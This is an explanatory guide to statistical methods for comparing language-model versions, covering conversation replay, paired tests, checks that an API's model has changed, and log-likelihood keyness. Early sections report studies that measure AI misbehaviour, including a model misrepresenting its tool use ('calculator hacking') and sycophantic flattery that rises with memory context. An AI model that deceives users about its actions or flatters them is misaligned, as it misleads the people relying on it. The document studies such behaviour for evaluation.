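Replaying real conversations can combine the realism of traffic with the control of fixed prompts. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the company takes recent conversations with the old model, removes the last reply and has the new model write another. Both versions therefore respond to the same messages from real users.

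Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5 models. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use. When the real rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had previously led models to misbehave, was right in 7 of 13. Replay's predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

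For GPT-5.4, however, replay was no better on average than assuming that nothing would change, partly because many rates stayed about the same. Replay's worst error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2.

Williams and colleagues separated errors caused by the test set-up from errors caused by the change in prompts. They first replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and prompts were the same as in real use, so any gap between the replayed and real rates had to come from the set-up, for example from tools that behaved differently. They then measured the effect of the change in prompts by comparing GPT-5.4's answers to messages from the GPT-5.2 period with its answers to messages from its own period. The largest errors came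 mainly from the set-up. With a perfect set-up, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Outsiders can do something similar with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to ChatGPT models in return for sharing their chats. In OpenAI's tests, predictions from 100,000 WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private traffic. The WildChat predictions are accurate enough to detect a tenfold change but not a 20% rise.

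Replay is limited because the old model wrote the earlier turns of the conversation, and users may behave differently with a new model. The results also depend on which conversations the analyst chooses. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.7 on conversations that users had shared through its feedback button and in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. It reports that Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship advice.

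A test like this can show whether a model can recover from a bad start, but the old version has to answer the same conversations again. Suppose a model flatters in 20% of its attempts at every prompt, and an analyst keeps only the prompts where it flattered on the first try. The original replies to those prompts have a flattery rate of 100%, but a second set of replies from the same model would have a rate of about 20%. An analyst who compared a new version with the original replies would report a large improvement even if the model's behaviour had not changed.

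### Settings to hold fixed

Most people use a model to which the company has added instructions, tools and stored information about the user. Any of these can change while the model stays the same.

| Setting | How it can mislead if it differs |
|---|---|
| System prompt | New instructions may cause a change that looks like a change in the model |
| Memory and earlier messages | The model adapts to what it knows about the user |
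| Tools | A web search may return different pages to the two versions |
| Reasoning effort, or how much a model works through before it answers | One version may get more time to notice a user's mistake |
| Temperature | One version's answers may vary more than the other's |
| Dated model snapshot | A name without a date may refer to a newer model next month |

The right choice depends on the claim. For a claim about the model, the analyst should give both versions the same settings. For a claim about the product, each version should have the settings that its users got. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt before it withdrew the model. As Willison documented, the old prompt told the model to "try to match the user's vibe", and the new one told it to avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". A comparison of the two days would show what users experienced but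 would not measure a change in the model. (OpenAI later said that the line about the vibe had not caused the problem.)

OpenAI also said that memory had made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, measured the effect of interaction context directly. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot for their everyday questions. The researchers then gave five models ten accounts of personal conflicts, adapted from Reddit posts whose authors the community had judged to be in the wrong. A judge counted a response as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

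Without any context, Gemini 2.5 Pro was sycophantic in 30% of its responses. The largest effect came from memory profiles, which summarise what a student's conversations revealed, together with an instruction to personalise the answer. The paper reports the increase for Gemini as "+45%", but this means 45 percentage points, because the figure comes from a linear regression on a yes-or-no outcome. The rate therefore rose to about 75%, whereas a relative increase of 45% would have brought it only to 43.5%.

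The increase was 33 points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change from its rate of 41%. So Gemini was less sycophantic than GPT-5.1 when neither had memory, but far more sycophantic when both did. As the regression is written, the 45-point figure applies to participants who were neither men nor politically liberal, a group of only eight out of 38. The researchers found no significant differences by gender or politics, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

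The full conversations had a smaller effect than the profiles on these three models, between 2 and 12 points, so the instruction to personalise may matter more than the information about the user. Even conversations that had nothing to do with the student raised sycophancy by 9 points for Gemini and 15 for Llama 4 Scout.

Some of the models in the same study accept temperatures from 0 to 2, others accept only 0 to 1, and GPT-5.1 has no temperature setting. Jain and colleagues used the middle of each range. Two versions from one company can also differ in this way, and then the best an analyst can do is use each version's default and report it.

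### Agents and follow-up questions

A model that works as an agent runs inside a scaffold, a program that decides what the model sees at each step and what happens to its output. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six models the same test questions directly and through three scaffolds, and analysed 60,112 answers. One scaffold, map-reduce, has the model split a question into parts, answer each separately and combine the results.

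On the same multiple-choice questions about sycophancy, a map-reduce scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's rate of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 percentage points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points. Averaging the two results would make the scaffold appear to have almost no effect. An analyst who tested an old version directly and a new one inside an agent could therefore find a large change in either direction even if the models did not differ.

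Part of the explanation is that map-reduce usually dropped the answer options when it split up a question, so the model was no longer answering a multiple-choice question. In a separate experiment, Gringras found that non-sycophantic answers were 19.6 points more common when the same questions were open-ended. A judge scored the open-ended answers and a simple program scored the multiple-choice ones, so some of this gap may come from the scoring. GPT-5.2 scored best on the multiple-choice questions and Opus 4.6 on the open-ended ones.

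The number of turns matters too. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) asked six older models whether hotel reviews were genuine. The models changed 4% to 11% of their answers when the user followed up with "Are you sure?" and 15% to 34% when the user disagreed outright.

The study's other figures are less reliable. The paper reports that user disagreement made models call reviews genuine 12.8 percentage points more often, but its results for the individual models average 11.2. It also reports that 19.4% of answers went from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right, which should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, but the reported fall is 6.3. The results support keeping the number and wording of follow-up messages the same for both versions, but they are too inconsistent to give a precise estimate of the messages' effect.

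### Has the provider changed the model?

Even a dated snapshot doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same. A provider may compress it to save money, change the software that runs it, or send a request to the wrong model. Gringras had to discard 2,000 sycophancy records because Gemini 2.5 Pro had answered instead of Gemini 3 Pro. Saving the model name returned with each response can catch such a mistake, but only if that name is correct.

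Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a check that doesn't depend on the provider's word. The analyst collects several replies to each of a set of prompts from a trusted copy of the model, or from the same service at an earlier date. The analyst then collects a second sample from the service as it is now. Single replies will differ anyway, so the test compares how similar the replies are within each sample and between the two samples:

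D = (average similarity within sample 1) + (average similarity within sample 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

The similarity of two replies to the same prompt is the number of positions at which they have the same token. Suppose two replies from the same sample share 12 tokens on average, and two replies from different samples share 9. Then D = 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. To test whether 6 is unusually large, the analyst shuffles the replies between the samples many times and recalculates D each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a D of at least 6.

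With about 10 replies per prompt and 25 prompts, the test typically detected compressed or watermarked models 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models. The outputs of 11 differed detectably from those of the model Meta had published.

Cheaper methods now make continuous checks possible. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, 2025) send the single letter "x" and request one token and the model's probabilities for the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly even when nothing has changed, so the researchers compare averages over several requests. At GPT-4.1's prices, an hourly check costs about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing. They monitored 189 services for over four months and found 37 probable changes across 29 of them.

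Only 23% of the services reachable through the gateway OpenRouter return token probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) offers an alternative that needs only the output. It looks for prompts at which a model is almost undecided between two tokens, because even a tiny change in the model can then alter the answer. A dishonest provider might recognise a test and answer it with the genuine model. Zhu, Ye and colleagues designed the method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) to avoid query patterns that would reveal the test.

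A positive result from such a test means that the outputs have changed, perhaps only because the provider moved to new hardware. It doesn't mean that the model has become, for example, more sycophantic. A negative result doesn't guarantee that the model is unchanged, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns in its study of unofficial resellers. The test is still worth running at the beginning and end of data collection, because a change in between would mix two models in one corpus.

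### Comparing prompt by prompt

If both versions answer the same prompts, the analyst can make a paired comparison, which is often much more sensitive than a comparison of two totals. Suppose each version answers the same 500 prompts once, and a judge finds sycophancy in 150 of the old responses (30%) and 170 of the new ones (34%). The usual test for two separate samples uses the combined rate of 32%:

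z = (0.34 − 0.30) / √(0.32 × 0.68 × (1/500 + 1/500)) = 0.04 / 0.0295 ≈ 1.4

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.17, which most analysts would not consider evidence of a change. But the calculation ignores what happened on each prompt:

| | New version sycophantic | New version not sycophantic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version sycophantic | 135 | 15 | 150 |
| Old version not sycophantic | 35 | 315 | 350 |
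| Total | 170 | 330 | 500 |

The versions behaved the same way on 450 prompts. Some questions draw flattery from both and some from neither, and these reveal nothing about the difference between the versions. On the other 50 prompts, the new version was worse 35 times and better 15 times. If the versions were equally sycophantic, each of these changes would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. McNemar's test measures how far the split is from even. With b changes in one direction and c in the other, its statistic is

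χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (15 − 35)² / (15 + 35) = 400 / 50 = 8

The p-value is about 0.005. The estimated rise is still 4 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval is now 1.3 to 6.7 points, compared with −1.8 to 9.8 points in the unpaired calculation.

Researchers use several forms of the test. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) uses the formula above to compare answers to the same prompts in Chinese and English. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) subtracts 1 from the difference between b and c before squaring it, which makes a significant result slightly less likely. Here the result would be 19² / 50 = 7.2. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) calculates the exact coin-toss probability instead, which is the safest choice when few prompts changed. For 15 against 35, that probability is 0.007, so all three versions lead to the same conclusion.

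The gain from pairing depends on how consistently the two versions respond to each prompt. If 100 prompts had changed one way and 120 the other, the totals could still be 30% and 34%, but χ² would be only 400 / 220 = 1.8. This is about the square of the unpaired z, because the two versions' responses to a prompt would be almost unrelated. The paired test is still the right one for shared prompts. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which compares different instructions on the same documents, calls an unpaired test on such data invalid and less powerful.

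Random variation in the answers also produces changes, even between two samples from the same version. These changes should go in each direction about equally often, so the evidence for a difference between versions is an imbalance between the two directions, not a large number of changes by itself. For measures that are not yes-or-no, such as the number of compliments in a response, the analyst can subtract the old value from the new one for each prompt and test whether the average difference differs from zero.

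## Finding changed words with log-likelihood keyness

McNemar's test suits a behaviour that the analyst has chosen in advance, but often nobody knows beforehand which words an update has changed. The analyst can then count every word in both corpora, score each one for keyness, usually with log-likelihood (G²), and sort the words by score.

### Why G² replaced chi-square

Earlier studies mostly used Pearson's chi-square, which adds up (O − E)² / E, where O is the observed count and E is the count expected if both corpora used the word at the same rate. Its p-values are based on the assumption that counts follow a normal distribution. Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, pointed out that this assumption works for common events but fails for rare ones, and that most of the vocabulary of any text is rare. In half a million words of Reuters news,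 even "headache", "meat" and "winter" each appeared fewer than five times.

If a word occurs once per 1,000 words on average, the chance of finding it at least once in a 100-word sample is 9.5%. The normal approximation gives 0.22%, which makes an unremarkable event seem about 40 times rarer than it is.

The chi-square error is worst when a small corpus is compared with a much larger one. Dunning compared chi-square and G² for texts of 100 and 10,000 words. In an invented example with those sizes, a word occurs 6 times in the short text and 100 times in the long one. Chi-square is 23.8, with a p-value of about 0.000001. G² is 11.5, with a p-value of 0.0007, and an exact calculation gives 0.0006. When both corpora are large and of equal size, as they often are in a version comparison, the two statistics nearly agree.

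Dunning used G² to find pairs of words that occur together. In 2000, Rayson and Garside applied it to whole frequency lists in *Comparing Corpora using Frequency Profiling*. In one test, they compared field reports from an air traffic control centre with 2.3 million words of spoken English, counting categories of meaning instead of single words. Organising and flying scored highest, as expected. The category "general objects" was more informative because it led them to the "strips", pieces of cardboard with flight details that the controllers relied on. "Science and technology" also scored highly, but only because the software had mistaken an interviewee's initials for pH, the measure of acidity. Rayson and Garside therefore used G² to rank items rather than test them, and expected the researcher to read examples of each high-scoring item before drawing conclusions.

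### Calculating G²

Suppose the phrase "to be honest" occurs 40 times in one million word tokens from the old version and 70 times in one million from the new.

| | New version | Old version | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To be honest" | 70 | 40 | 110 |
| Everything else | 999,930 | 999,960 | 1,999,890 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

If both versions used the phrase at the same rate, the best estimate of that rate would be 110 / 2,000,000, or 55 per million. Each version's expected count is this rate times its number of tokens, which gives 55 for both. If the new corpus had twice as many tokens as the old one, its expected count would be twice as high, so the analyst should enter raw counts, not rates per million.

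G² compares how well two explanations fit the counts. Either both versions share one rate, or each has its own. For a rate p, the probability of k occurrences in n tokens is proportional to

L(p, k, n) = p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

The shared rate that fits best is p = 55 per million. The separate rates that fit best are the observed ones, p₁ = 70 and p₂ = 40 per million. With a and b as the two counts and n₁ and n₂ as the corpus sizes, G² is twice the logarithm of the ratio between the two fits:

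G² = 2 × ln [ L(p₁, a, n₁) × L(p₂, b, n₂) / ( L(p, a, n₁) × L(p, b, n₂) ) ]

Because p₁ / p is the same as 70 / 55, an observed count divided by its expected count, the formula simplifies to

G² = 2 × Σ O × ln(O / E)

where the sum runs over the four inner cells of the table. The first row contributes

2 × (70 × ln(70/55) + 40 × ln(40/55)) = 2 × (16.88 − 12.74) ≈ 8.3

The second row adds only 0.0005, so most keyword tools use the two-term form, which leaves that row out. According to Rayson and Potts, this doesn't affect the order of the list.

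The two-term formula is safe for words but not for shares of responses. Suppose 450 of 1,000 old responses contain a compliment, and 500 of 1,000 new ones do. The two-term formula gives 2.6 (p = 0.10), while the four-cell formula gives 5.0 (p = 0.025). The two-term formula leaves out the responses without a compliment, which contribute nearly half of the four-cell value because they are about as numerous as those with one.

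To turn G² into a p-value, analysts compare it with a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. The cut-offs are 3.84 for a p-value of 0.05, 6.63 for 0.01 and 15.13 for 0.0001. A G² of 8.3 has a p-value of about 0.004.

### Evidence and size

With ten times as much text and the same rates, the phrase would occur 400 times in ten million old tokens and 700 times in ten million new ones. Every term of the formula would be ten times as large, so G² would rise to about 83, but the new version would still use the phrase 1.75 times as often as the old one. G² therefore measures how much evidence there is for a difference and indicates little about its size.

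Changes of very different sizes can have the same G² score. In an example by Rayson and Potts, two words both have a G² of 17.0. The first occurs 100 times in one corpus of 10,000 words and 50 times in another of the same size, so it is twice as frequent in the first corpus. The second occurs 1,000 times in one corpus of 100,000 words and 824 times in another of the same size, so it is only 21% more frequent in the first corpus.

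For the size of a change, the analyst needs an effect size. The simplest is the percentage difference, which is (70 − 40) / 40 = 75% here. CASS's *Log Ratio*, a short guide from a corpus research centre at Lancaster University, recommends the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the two relative frequencies:

log ratio = log₂(70 / 40) ≈ 0.81

A log ratio of 0 means no change, 1 means the frequency has doubled, and 2 means it has quadrupled. A halving is −1, the same distance from 0 as a doubling, whereas in percentages the two changes are −50% and +100%. The log ratio also helps to find words whose frequency has stayed the same, which CASS calls "lockwords". A low G² is not enough to identify them, because it may only mean that the word is rare.

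Sorting by effect size can rank rare words highly because of chance differences. A word that occurs once in the old corpus and eight times in the new one has a log ratio of 3, and a large vocabulary contains many such words by chance. *Simple maths for keywords* notes that simple ratios fill the top of the list with rare words, even though a rise from 1,000 to 10,000 per million would be far more surprising than other tenfold differences. One remedy is to add the same number to both rates before dividing. Adding 100 per million gives a ratio of 110 / 101, or 1.09, for a rise from 1 to 10, and 10,100 / 1,100, or 9.2, for a rise from 1,000 to 10,000. The choice of number is arbitrary, and a larger one favours more common words.

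*Key words and keyness* reports from earlier comparisons that sorting words by the size of the difference can give quite a different list from sorting them by the strength of the evidence. An analyst who publishes only one list should at least give both numbers for each word.

### Kilgarriff's objection

People choose words for a purpose and never at random. Kilgarriff (2005), in *Language is never, ever, ever, random*, concluded that the assumption of exactly equal rates is always false, so a test will reject it for almost any word if the corpora are large enough. Kilgarriff compared this to supermarket purchases. Cat food and shoe polish have no obvious connection, but both may sell slightly better on Saturdays or in towns, so a billion shopping trips would probably reveal some association. Similarly, retraining a model probably shifts the probability of nearly every word a little.

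Kilgarriff also ran an experiment, randomly dividing 820 long texts from the British National Corpus, a large collection of British English, into two halves. If the words had been distributed at random, each half would have contributed about 0.5 to a word's chi-square on average. For the ten most common words, the average contribution was 18.8. The average was generally lower for less common words, falling to 1.2 for the rarest group, still more than twice the expected value.

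The texts in this experiment were assigned at random, so there was no systematic difference between the halves to find. The test still reported significant differences because it assumes that occurrences of a word are independent, whereas a text that uses a word once is likely to use it again. This clustering makes the p-values too small. A separate problem is that real but trivial differences become significant in large corpora, though an effect size shows how small they are. *Assessing keyness using permutation tests* (Mildenberger, 2023) offers a way to calculate p-values for G² or the log ratio without assumptions about how words are arranged in documents.

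Koplenig (2019) argued that corpus linguists should abandon significance tests because a collection of naturally occurring texts does not meet the assumptions needed for conclusions about a whole language. The objection applies less to version comparisons with fixed prompts, because the analyst can have each version answer as often as necessary, and the replies are a random sample of what that version would write in response to those prompts. It applies more to screenshots, or to conversations that users chose to share.

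### Combining size and evidence

One way to get both into a single score is to calculate a confidence interval for the log ratio and rank words by the end of the interval that is closer to zero. For counts a and b in corpora of equal size, an approximate 95% interval is

( ln(a / b) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b) ) / ln 2

For 70 and 40 occurrences, the interval runs from 0.25 to 1.37, so the word's score is 0.25. With ten times the data, the interval narrows to between 0.63 and 0.98, and the score rises to 0.63. If the rates stayed the same, more data would never raise the score above 0.81. If the interval includes zero, the score is zero.

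*Measuring Keyness* recommends a score of this kind as best practice, and the software described in R Documentation's *keyness* uses one by default. That manual warns that G² tends to favour frequent words and that the log ratio tends to give rare words "spuriously high scores".

Bayes factors are another option. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if the rate changed, divided by their probability if it did not. This requires a prior, an assumption about which sizes of change were plausible before anyone saw the data. A common approximation for keyness avoids choosing one explicitly:

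Bayes factor ≈ exp( (G² − ln N) / 2 )

N is the total number of tokens in both corpora. For the phrase "to be honest", the formula gives a Bayes factor of exp((8.3 − 14.5) / 2), or about 1/22. The evidence would favour no change by 22 to 1, although the p-value is 0.004, because the formula implicitly treats enormous changes as plausible and a rise of 75% fits that expectation poorly. If the analyst instead expects log ratios to follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1, so that about two thirds of changes would be smaller than a doubling or halving, the Bayes factor is about 11 in favour of a change.

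Bayes factors account for the fact that separate rates always fit at least as well as a shared one. But the same counts can favour a change under one prior and no change under another, so a Bayes factor means little unless the analyst reports the prior. With ten times the data, the Bayes factor strongly favours a change under both priors.

### Log-odds with a prior

Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008) had a related problem. They wanted to find the words that distinguish Democrats from Republicans in speeches to the US Senate, and found that common methods ranked either very common or very rare words too highly. Their solution uses a third corpus as background. For each word, the analyst adds the background count α to the counts from both versions, as if each version had already written that much ordinary text. The next step is to compare the odds of the word, meaning its count divided by the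 count of all other words:

δ = ln[ (a + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − a − α) ] − ln[ (b + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − b − α) ]

Here α₀ is the total size of the background, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two corpora. Dividing δ by its approximate standard error gives the score that the method uses for ranking:

z = δ / √( 1/(a + α) + 1/(b + α) )

If "to be honest" occurs 10 times in the background, the method compares 80 with 50 instead of 70 with 40. Then δ is about 0.47, its standard error is 0.18 and z is 2.6.

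In the following invented example, the two versions and the background each have one million tokens. The background could be a mix of other models' replies. The bound is whichever end of the log ratio's confidence interval is closer to zero.

| Word or phrase | Old | New | Background | G² | Log ratio | Bound | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| genuinely | 200 | 320 | 50 | 27.9 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 4.8 |
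| the | 60,000 | 61,100 | 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 2.4 |
| tapestry | 2 | 13 | 8 | 9.0 | 2.70 | 0.55 | 1.9 |
| to be honest | 40 | 70 | 10 | 8.3 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 2.6 |

Each score produces a different order. G² puts "the" in second place, although its frequency rose by less than 2%. The log ratio puts "tapestry" first from only 15 occurrences. The z-score moves "tapestry" to the bottom, because adding the background counts changes 13 against 2 to 21 against 10. It moves "to be honest" to second place, because the phrase is rare in the background, so its counts change less.

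The z-score still measures evidence and grows with the size of the two corpora, as G² does, which is why "the" remains above "tapestry". It also depends on the size of the background. With a background of only 100,000 tokens and the same proportions, the z-score for "the" would rise to 3.2, returning it to second place. For a reader who wants to know which habits changed noticeably, ranking by the bound is probably more useful, since it puts "the" last.

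### Testing thousands of words

McEnery and Hardie (2012) note that keyword tools typically run many thousands of significance tests that the user does not see. With 20,000 unchanged words and a significance cut-off of 0.01, a tool will flag about 200 by chance, so a list of the top 50 words could consist entirely of false alarms.

The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests. To keep the chance of even one false alarm at or below 5%, the analyst would require a p-value under 0.05 / 20,000 = 0.0000025, which corresponds to a G² of about 22. In the invented table, only "genuinely" would pass. The correction is so strict that it will miss many real changes of moderate size.

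A less strict approach is to control the false-discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms among the words on the final list. In the usual method, by Benjamini and Hochberg, the analyst sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank k for which

p(k) ≤ (k / m) × q

where q is the share of false alarms the analyst is willing to accept. The first k words go on the list. Suppose 400 of the 20,000 words have a p-value of 0.001 or less. Chance alone would produce about 20 such words, and 20 out of 400 is 5%, so all 400 can stay if q is 5%. "To be honest", with a p-value of 0.004, could only join them if at least 1,600 words had p-values that low. The analyst still wouldn't know which of the words on the list are the false alarms.

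Correcting p-values was also one of the replies to Kilgarriff. In a mailing-list post, *Help in Applying Appropriate Statistical Test and Its Interpretation*, Gries (2010) wrote that corrected p-values sometimes do "*exactly*" what they should. Gries was responding to advice that corpus linguists should ignore any difference smaller than a factor of two.

Kilgarriff's figures suggest that Bonferroni correction works for most of the less common words but not for the most common ones. The experiment covered about 82,000 words, for which the corrected cut-off would be a chi-square of about 25. For the ten most common words, the chi-square contributions from the two halves added up to about 38 on average. Many of those words would still have been false alarms, because correction adjusts for the number of tests and doesn't fix p-values that were too small to begin with. For most groups of less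 common words, the average was between 2 and 14, well below the cut-off.

Even a word that survives correction tends to look more changed than it is, because the analyst picked it for its extreme count. Suppose 20,000 words each have a true rate of 50 per million in both versions, and the analyst collects one million tokens from each version. One or two of them will probably show a difference as large as 30 against 70. The analyst might report that such a word had more than doubled in frequency, with a p-value of about 0.00005. In a fresh sample, it would most likely occur about 50 times in each version.

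The analyst should therefore use one set of responses to find candidate words and another to test them. The second set needs new prompts as well as new replies, because the first prompts may have favoured a word by accident. If the analyst tests only "to be honest" in the new data, the result needs no correction for multiple tests. Splitting an existing collection in half also works if the analyst does it before looking at any counts. Fresh data is easier to obtain for a language model than for most subjects of corpus research, at least while both versions are running.

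### Scientific papers before and after ChatGPT

*What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (Miletić and Falk, May 2026) uses G² to study how chatbots have changed scientific writing. It compares 20,259 papers on language technology from 2020 to 2022 with 17,501 from July 2023 to the end of 2024. Each group contains slightly over 100 million tokens. Leaving out the first half of 2023 keeps the periods before and after ChatGPT clearly apart.

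Of the 71,993 nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs that occurred in both periods, 9,353 (13%) had a G² above 15.13. If the test's assumptions held, chance alone should have produced about seven. In corpora this large, though, small changes have very high scores. The verb "use" fell 11%, from 5,280 to 4,675 occurrences per million, and has a G² of 3,754. "Notably" tripled, from 34 to 101 per million, but has a lower G², 3,524. "Underscore" became 21 times as frequent and has a G² of 5,820.

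A bigger difficulty is that G² cannot separate a change in style from other changes, such as a change in the papers' subject. The noun "prompt" rose from 169 to 910 per million, with a G² of 56,680, because researchers were writing about prompts. The phrase "name or uniquely identify individual" (the counts ignore word endings) rose from 0.1 to 17.8 per million, presumably because authors had begun to include a standard checklist on responsible research.

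Miletić and Falk therefore created a second pair of corpora in which the topic stayed the same. They took a paragraph from each of 3,000 papers published in 2022 and had GPT-3.5 improve it, using requests that colleagues and students reported using, such as "Please polish the following text". They calculated G² for the originals and the edited versions, and took the 100 words that the edits had changed most for each part of speech and direction of change. They then checked whether these included the words that had changed most in the published papers.

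The two comparisons agreed on 19 of the 20 adverbs with the strongest rises and falls, including "additionally", "notably" and "very". They agreed on only 3 of the 20 nouns: "capability", "limitation" and "response". Most of the other nouns were technical terms such as "embedding", whose frequency had changed with the field. The comparisons also did not agree on "underscore", despite its steep rise. There may have been too few edited passages to show an increase, or authors may have used newer models that use the word more than GPT-3.5 does.

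The second comparison also shows how G² depends on corpus size. In the edited passages, "use" fell by 33%, three times the decline in the published papers, but its G² is only 143.

Miletić and Falk attribute the change in style at least partly to language models. The match between the two comparisons supports this, although researchers may also have picked up the vocabulary from reading text that models wrote or edited. How much of the published text a model had edited can't be worked out from these figures. If the later papers mixed unedited text with text edited like the 3,000 paragraphs, the fall in "use" would imply that models had edited about a third of the text. The rise in "utilize" would imply only about a sixth, since the word doubled in the papers but became 7.4 times as frequent in the edited paragraphs.

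## Checking whether a few texts carry the result

G² and the log ratio use only a word's total in each corpus, so they come out the same whether 100 occurrences come from 100 replies or from one reply that repeats itself. Before claiming that a new version favours a word, the analyst has to check how the word's occurrences are spread across replies.

### Why words cluster

Kilgarriff illustrated the problem with whelks, a kind of sea snail. If a corpus includes one book about whelks, the word will occur many times and look common, although its use is limited to one context (as retold in Lancaster University's manual for its corpus program LancsBox). The same problem arose in a comparison of national varieties of English, where a chi-square test ranked "thalidomide" among the most typical words of British English. Bestgen (2017), in *Getting rid of the Chi-square and Log-likelihood tests*,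 notes that all 55 occurrences came from a single text. In two corpora of equal size, 55 occurrences against none would give a G² of 76.

Most words, not only unusual ones like these, tend to recur within a text once they have appeared. Bestgen cites a study by Church, who used mentions of Noriega as an example. Suppose the chance that a document mentions Noriega is p. If mentions were independent, the chance of two would be about p², but Church found it closer to p/2. When p is 1 in 1,000, that is 1 in 2,000 instead of 1 in a million. Repetition has a further cause in language models. The text a model has already written is part of the input for its next token, so one use of a phrase can make another more likely.

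G² assumes independence, so clustering can badly distort its p-values. If clustering makes the variance of a count four times as large as G² assumes, the true standard error is twice the assumed one. A result that appears to be 1.96 standard errors from zero is then only 0.98 away, and a test with a cut-off of 0.05 gives a false alarm 33% of the time. In Kilgarriff's random split of the British National Corpus, the variance for the ten most common words was about 38 times what independence implies.

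### Swearing in 50 of 2,655 runs

Vals AI's *Inkling 2 Small* (2026) is a good example because it reports both the number of occurrences and the number of texts. Vals AI, a company that tests language models, ran Thinking Machines' model Inkling 2 Small as an agent on 13 benchmarks, or sets of test tasks. It then searched the model's reasoning and messages from 2,655 runs for the word "fuck". It did not search the commands the model sent to its tools or the results that came back.

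The word occurred 316 times in 50 runs. Two runs account for 241 of these (76%), one with 185 and the other with 56. The remaining 48 runs contain 75 in total, and most have only one.

In the run with 185, the model's task was to find an asteroid's orbit. In a single reply of over half a million characters, as long as a novel, it repeated a handful of sentences and used some form of the word 158 times. The loop continued for another 37 steps, until it had filled the context window, the most text the model can take in. The run with 56, where the task was to repair a risk-scoring program, ended the same way.

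| Benchmark | Runs | Runs with the word | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | 200 | 20 | 10.0% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 70 | 5 | 7.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 198 | 9 | 4.5% |
| SRE Bench | 262 | 10 | 3.8% |
| Code Migration | 60 | 2 | 3.3% |
| EMB | 102 | 1 | 1.0% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 479 | 2 | 0.4% |
| BioMysteryBench | 269 | 1 | 0.4% |
| Five others | 1,015 | 0 | 0% |

All 50 runs with the word had at least 100 steps, and 48 had at least 200. The word appeared in 29 of the 370 runs with 500 steps or more. The five benchmarks at the top of the table also had the longest runs, averaging 338 to 1,180 steps, so Vals AI could not tell whether length alone was responsible.

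Of the 48 graded runs with swearing, 46 failed, compared with about 75% of all graded runs. Swearing is therefore a sign of failure, perhaps only because it occurs in long runs. Vals AI concluded that swearing does not predict failure, based on the overall failure rate and the fact that 96% of the failed runs contained no swearing. But the 96% figure shows only that most failures occur without swearing.

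The total depends heavily on the counting rules. Vals AI counted variants such as "fucking", but not the programming languages "brainfuck" and "boolfuck", the gene name "FucK" or censored forms such as "F*CK". In one run, whose task was to rebuild a program that draws images in a terminal, the model wrote the censored form 787 times and the uncensored word five times. Including those 787 would have raised the total to 1,103, with 72% of it from this one run, but the number of runs would have stayed at 50.

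### Counting words and counting runs

One way to measure clustering is to divide the variance of the counts per text by their mean. Kilgarriff (1996), in *The variance of common words of English*, used the mean and variance of a word's counts across documents of equal length for this purpose. If the occurrences of a rare word are independent and the texts are equally long, the counts follow a Poisson distribution. Its variance equals its mean, so the ratio is 1. For Inkling 2 Small,

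mean = 316 / 2,655 = 0.119

variance ≈ (185² + 56² + 200 − 2,655 × 0.119²) / 2,654 ≈ 14.1

ratio ≈ 14.1 / 0.119 ≈ 119

The resemblance between 0.119 and 119 is a coincidence. The 200 approximates the sum of the squared counts of the other 48 runs. Vals AI lists only some of these counts, but they are enough to place the sum between 183 and 213. Any value in that range gives nearly the same result.

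Differences in run length would raise the ratio even without clustering, but only slightly here. If the standard deviation of the lengths were three times their mean, independent occurrences would give a ratio of 1 + 0.119 × 3², or 2.1. Without the two loops, the ratio falls to between 2.4 and 2.8, so nearly all of the clustering comes from them. With a ratio of 119, the 316 occurrences provide about as much information about the model's rate of swearing as roughly three independent occurrences would (316 / 119).

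Suppose that another version attempts the same tasks and writes the same amount of text, but never falls into a loop. It uses the word 75 times, in 48 runs. The result of the comparison then depends on what the analyst counts:

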